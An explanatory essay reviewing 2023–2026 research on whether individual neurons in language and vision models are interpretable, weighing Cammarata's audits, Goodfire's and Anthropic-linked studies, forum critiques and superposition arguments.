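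This is good evidence that neurons are no worse than SAE features as components of a circuit, at least on simple sentences with 40 test pairs per task. It is weaker evidence that people can read them, because 200 neurons could control a verb without any of them having a meaning a person would recognise. Another experiment by Arora and colleagues comes closer to showing that neurons are readable. It used questions that require a model to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small groups of neurons for particular steps, such as mapping the city to the state, and changed the model's answer by altering them.

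### Cammarata's explanation

Cammarata makes a much broader claim. He now thinks the car signal in the 2019 circuit was not stored in the dog neurons at all, because no later neuron reads that combination of them. He blames the unreadable last layer of Inception v1 on problems with the network's design, and says weak tools made the layer look worse. When he retrained the network with later design improvements but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

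He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks combine unrelated things in one neuron when they have too few neurons, the smallest versions should have had the most arbitrary neurons. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories. For example, a small version might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. This is probably his best evidence against superposition as an explanation of that network, because the two accounts predict different results and he tested both ends of the range. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have far more to store.

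He estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job and about 7% had two related jobs. He and his colleagues did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. The simple neurons described at the start could only output zero or a positive number, but neurons in most current language models compute two weighted sums and combine them as

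activation = SiLU(first sum) × second sum

where SiLU is a smooth function that stays close to zero for negative inputs. With a first sum of 3 and a second of 2, the activation is about 5.7. If the second sum is −2, the activation is −5.7. The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed list of numbers, w, to the residual stream, so its negative pole has the opposite effect from its positive one. It makes sense to examine them separately.

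But the share of clean poles can overstate the share of readable neurons. A neuron that responded to dogs when positive and to tax law when negative would have two clean poles. If 90% of poles are clean and a neuron's two poles are independent, both will be clean in 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9), and many of those will still respond to different things for each sign. The neurons in Bricken and colleagues' model had only a positive pole, so their score is not directly comparable with the 90%.

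Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. He thinks that during training, neurons develop new responses from earlier ones. One neuron at first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The combination would baffle someone who saw only the finished neuron, but its history explains it. Researchers can check such a history by examining copies of the network saved during training.

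### The Titanic neuron

One of Cammarata's examples shows how hard it can be to count a neuron's functions. A neuron in his audit responded to passages about the *Titanic*, but the tool that summarised its activity also reported unrelated functions. When Cammarata examined the passages behind those other functions, the next word was often "boat". The tool had missed this because it looked only at the text before where the neuron was active.

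The explanation is plausible, because language models predict the next word, and a tool that ignores that word has a defect. A sceptic can also test the explanation without assuming that neurons are clean, by counting how often "boat" follows in those passages, then removing the neuron and checking whether the model becomes less likely to predict "boat".

Repeating this across a thousand neurons causes a problem. Cammarata says apparent second jobs almost always turn out to be something of this kind when his team examines them in depth. But if researchers examine a result closely only when it shows a second job, they correct the tool's errors in only one direction. Suppose 800 of 1,000 poles have one job and the other 200 have a second. The tool wrongly reports a second job for 80 of the 800 and misses the second job in 100 of the 200. A careful check of every reported second job clears the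 80 but doesn't catch the 100 that the tool missed, so the researchers conclude that 900 poles have one job. Einstein and de Haas stopped checking too early in much the same way. Checking a random sample of the poles that the tool reported as having one job would expose the problem.

Analysts can also disagree about what counts as one job. The neuron activated more weakly on other voyages, steam engines and technologies of the period, and an analyst could count all of this as one subject or several, depending on how strict she is. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on how far down the weak activations an analyst goes and on whether she treats, say, similar idioms in two languages as one thing. He says he included a number because early reviewers felt lost without one. He prefers to ask why things share a neuron, and estimates from small samples that about 97% of the strongly activated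 cases are not arbitrary mixtures.

That estimate is even harder to test than the 90%, because people can find a connection between almost any two things. Cat faces and the fronts of cars, for example, both have a pair of round, shiny objects side by side. A reader can't learn much from the 97% without knowing how often the same analysts would find a connection between two jobs taken at random from different neurons.

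### Predicting a neuron from its description

In November, Goodfire published a more formal study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), with Cammarata among its five authors. The study examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small groups of neurons, called experts. The other experts are not used for that token.

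Their tests looked for problems that could make neurons unusable. Nobody could summarise a neuron whose meaning depended on a vast number of weak activations, so for each token they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. A neuron might also have too many roles for a short description, so they traced which earlier parts of the network activated each neuron and which later parts used its output, then grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect.

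Finally, AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a description of it. Given the description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the team removed the neuron and replaced its strong activations with values that a model had guessed, token by token, from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. A model could also use the descriptions to write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

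The 95% does not rule out a second, unrelated function for the neuron. If half of the passages activate the neuron, a description that identifies nine in ten of them and never wrongly picks random text scores 95%. The missing tenth could reflect the second function. Text that activates a neuron very strongly may also involve only its main function. The 73% is better evidence, because a description has to predict roughly when and how strongly the neuron activates, and because the test measures the effect on the model.

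Tigges and colleagues also include random directions as baselines. If neurons are natural units, they should have clearly fewer modes than random directions, which mix many neurons and have no special place in the network's design. Without that difference, the results might mostly reflect how easy text is to describe, as happened when SAEs on random networks earned good interpretability scores.

The paper's claim is more careful than the essay's title. It accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but argues that whether a neuron is called polysemantic can depend on what an analyst counts as a single concept. It therefore focuses on a neuron's computational role and treats the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary.

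### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, went further in the same direction by looking at what each neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what activates it. Shone did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Dunlap is at the company. Their best example is a neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B that is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John, who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John", though it is clearly polysemantic if judged only by what activates it. An automatic description of when the neuron is active did not mention the name.

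In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when it was moved to most other layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, and making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them, but these neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

The 1% figure does not contradict the older findings. A neuron always adds the same list of numbers, w, scaled by its activation, so it can have ten unrelated triggers and still contribute one concept. The John neuron illustrates why describing a neuron's output may be more useful than describing its triggers. But someone who knows only what the neuron outputs, and sees that it is active, can't tell whether the model is processing a request about hacking or one about the Bible.

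Shone and Dunlap interpret w with another new instrument, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which estimates how a change inside the model would affect the words it produces, averaged over many texts. In its October update, Anthropic reported that some positions in those texts give very noisy estimates that corrupt the average. An improved version of the lens discards most of these positions and filters out spurious words. A faulty lens could make the 1% figure too high or too low, by missing a second concept or showing one that isn't there. Shone and Dunlap partly guard against this by switching neurons off to see what changes.

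*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) raises a deeper worry about reading w as one concept. Hewitt trained one direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. He also found pairs of directions that each steered towards one task but together steered towards a third, unrelated one. Neurons, too, add their directions at varying strengths and in combination, so their effects may not be as simple as a list of words suggests. But Hewitt searched for directions with these properties, and Makelov and colleagues showed with their patches that such a search can find effects a model does not normally use. Hewitt's result does not establish that any ordinary neuron behaves this way.

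In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap also tested neurons as tools, choosing them by their triggers and outputs, without training or labelled examples. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than trained classifiers, and steered models about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had undergone further training. This is a better practical record than SAE features had when they needed labelled data to steer well, although usefulness cannot prove that a neuron has one meaning.

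### More neurons to read

Several critics have asked whether Goodfire's results hold elsewhere. The forum account inneratom-ai (2026) posted the most detailed reply so far, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, on 28 November. The group behind the account tested 23 open models, ranging from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token to stay within the 2.9% rise in loss.

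Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has about 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The count also rose with size in the three other families of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token. The increase ranged from 1.4-fold in Granite to about sixfold in Qwen3.

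These figures give each side some support. The falling share fits Goodfire's claim that networks are sparse, while the rising count means that explaining a large model's prediction neuron by neuron requires reading far more neurons. Neither figure shows whether a typical neuron has a single function. The count may also overstate the trend, because larger models usually have lower loss. An allowance of 2.9% is 0.087 on a loss of 3 but only 0.058 on a loss of 2, so the test was probably stricter for the larger models.

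The group's criticism of the original 92.2% is more damaging. Besides the experts that the router chooses, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that works on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. They kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%. If the shared expert has 512 neurons, the share they really kept was

(320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) ≈ 18%

which matches inneratom-ai's figure. When the group ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the allowance. That is still sparse, but it is half as much again as the published number.

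Using a mixture-of-experts model may also have made neurons in general look more readable. Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found that neurons in experts are consistently less polysemantic than those in dense models, and that the gap widens when the router uses fewer experts. But Cammarata reports roughly similar results for both kinds of model, and his 90% comes from a dense one. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, because they looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering method, rather than the router, sorted the same tokens. The group had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, and warns that that model's router may work differently.

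In another forum reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used. A description that works on familiar prose could fail on the inputs that worry safety researchers most. They suggest testing on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. They also propose, sensibly, that an explanation should at minimum predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

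inneratom-ai asked Goodfire for criticism, but no public answer seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### Superposition in one place and not another

Readable neurons and superposition may coexist in different parts of a network, although the essay's title treats them as rivals. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that language models working near full capacity compress features in the residual stream but not in their neurons.

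Her main reason is noise. Directions that overlap slightly interfere with one another. In a residual stream with 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. If a hundred other features are active, their combined interference with any one feature is about

√100 × 0.02 = 0.2

or a fifth of that feature's own strength. A network can probably tolerate this once. If the neurons that read the stream were in superposition too, they would add more noise, which later layers would have to cope with. Linsefors doubts that it would be worth the network's while to devote capacity to correcting the errors.

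She also points out that the residual stream needs compression much more, since it carries the output of every layer. Her remaining evidence comes from VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a network's weights into simpler parts. It finds fewer parts in use in the MLP blocks than there are neurons, whereas superposition there should produce more. How much this shows depends on whether VPD finds all the parts, and people ask the same kind of question about SAEs.

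If Linsefors is right, Cammarata's view of neurons is compatible with superposition. Researchers who study the residual stream would still need a way to separate overlapping features, while those who study neurons might not, although neurons in different layers connect through the residual stream, where features overlap.

### New evidence and a new question

Much of the apparent reversal since 2023 comes from asking something different.

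| Work | What it asked about neurons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Can a person say what activates one? | Median score of 0 out of 14 |
| OpenAI's 2023 project | Does a description predict its activity? | About 1.7% by the most generous measure |
| Arora and colleagues | How many control a simple behaviour? | About 100 to 200 |
| Cammarata | How many jobs does each pole have? | About 90% have one main job |
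| Tigges and colleagues | Does a description predict its activity and effect? | 95% detection, 73% of repairable damage recovered |
| Shone and Dunlap | Does it add two unrelated concepts at once? | In about 1% of sampled cases or fewer |

Tigges and colleagues' descriptions come closest to answering OpenAI's old question. The improvement looks real, though the tests concentrate on strong activations. The retrained vision networks and the re-examination of the cars and dogs are also new evidence on an old question. Arora and colleagues corrected a comparison that had put neurons at a disadvantage. The 1% figure belongs to a different argument, because nobody in 2023 had measured how often neurons contribute two concepts at once.

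Changing the question is legitimate, and the new one may well be better. Bricken and colleagues had already wanted a good unit to have both understandable triggers and understandable effects. But a reader who compares 1.7% with 90%, or 0 out of 14 with 1%, will think the evidence has shifted more than it has. Researchers could settle the old dispute by redefining the problem, as happened with the bicycle tyre, while neurons still responded to the same unrelated inputs.

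### What would change minds

Cammarata has more or less named one finding that should change his mind, a second superposition circuit. A critic would have to show that a feature is spread over unrelated neurons and that later neurons depend on the combination. Scrambling that combination while leaving each neuron's usual function intact would then damage the network's use of the feature. Linsefors should change her mind if a method that succeeds on networks with known parts found many more parts than neurons in the MLP blocks.

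The 90% figure needs a blind labelling test, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of it. A convincing study would show raters pairs of texts, some activating the same pole and some activating different poles, and ask whether each pair belongs together. If the raters accepted most of the different-pole pairs, the figure would mean very little. If they rejected nearly all of those and accepted about nine in ten of the same-pole pairs, sceptics would have to concede that most poles have a recognisable function. The sample should include weak activations and unusual text, since critics expect problems there.

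An experiment that applies the tools of 2026 to the models of 2023, and the old tools to the new models, would need no new theory and should also interest researchers who still think neurons are unreadable. If the new tools made the neurons in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model readable, the old verdict was mostly due to the old tools. If those neurons stayed unreadable while neurons in newer models did not, the networks themselves have changed, and the researchers of 2023 may have been right about the networks they had.
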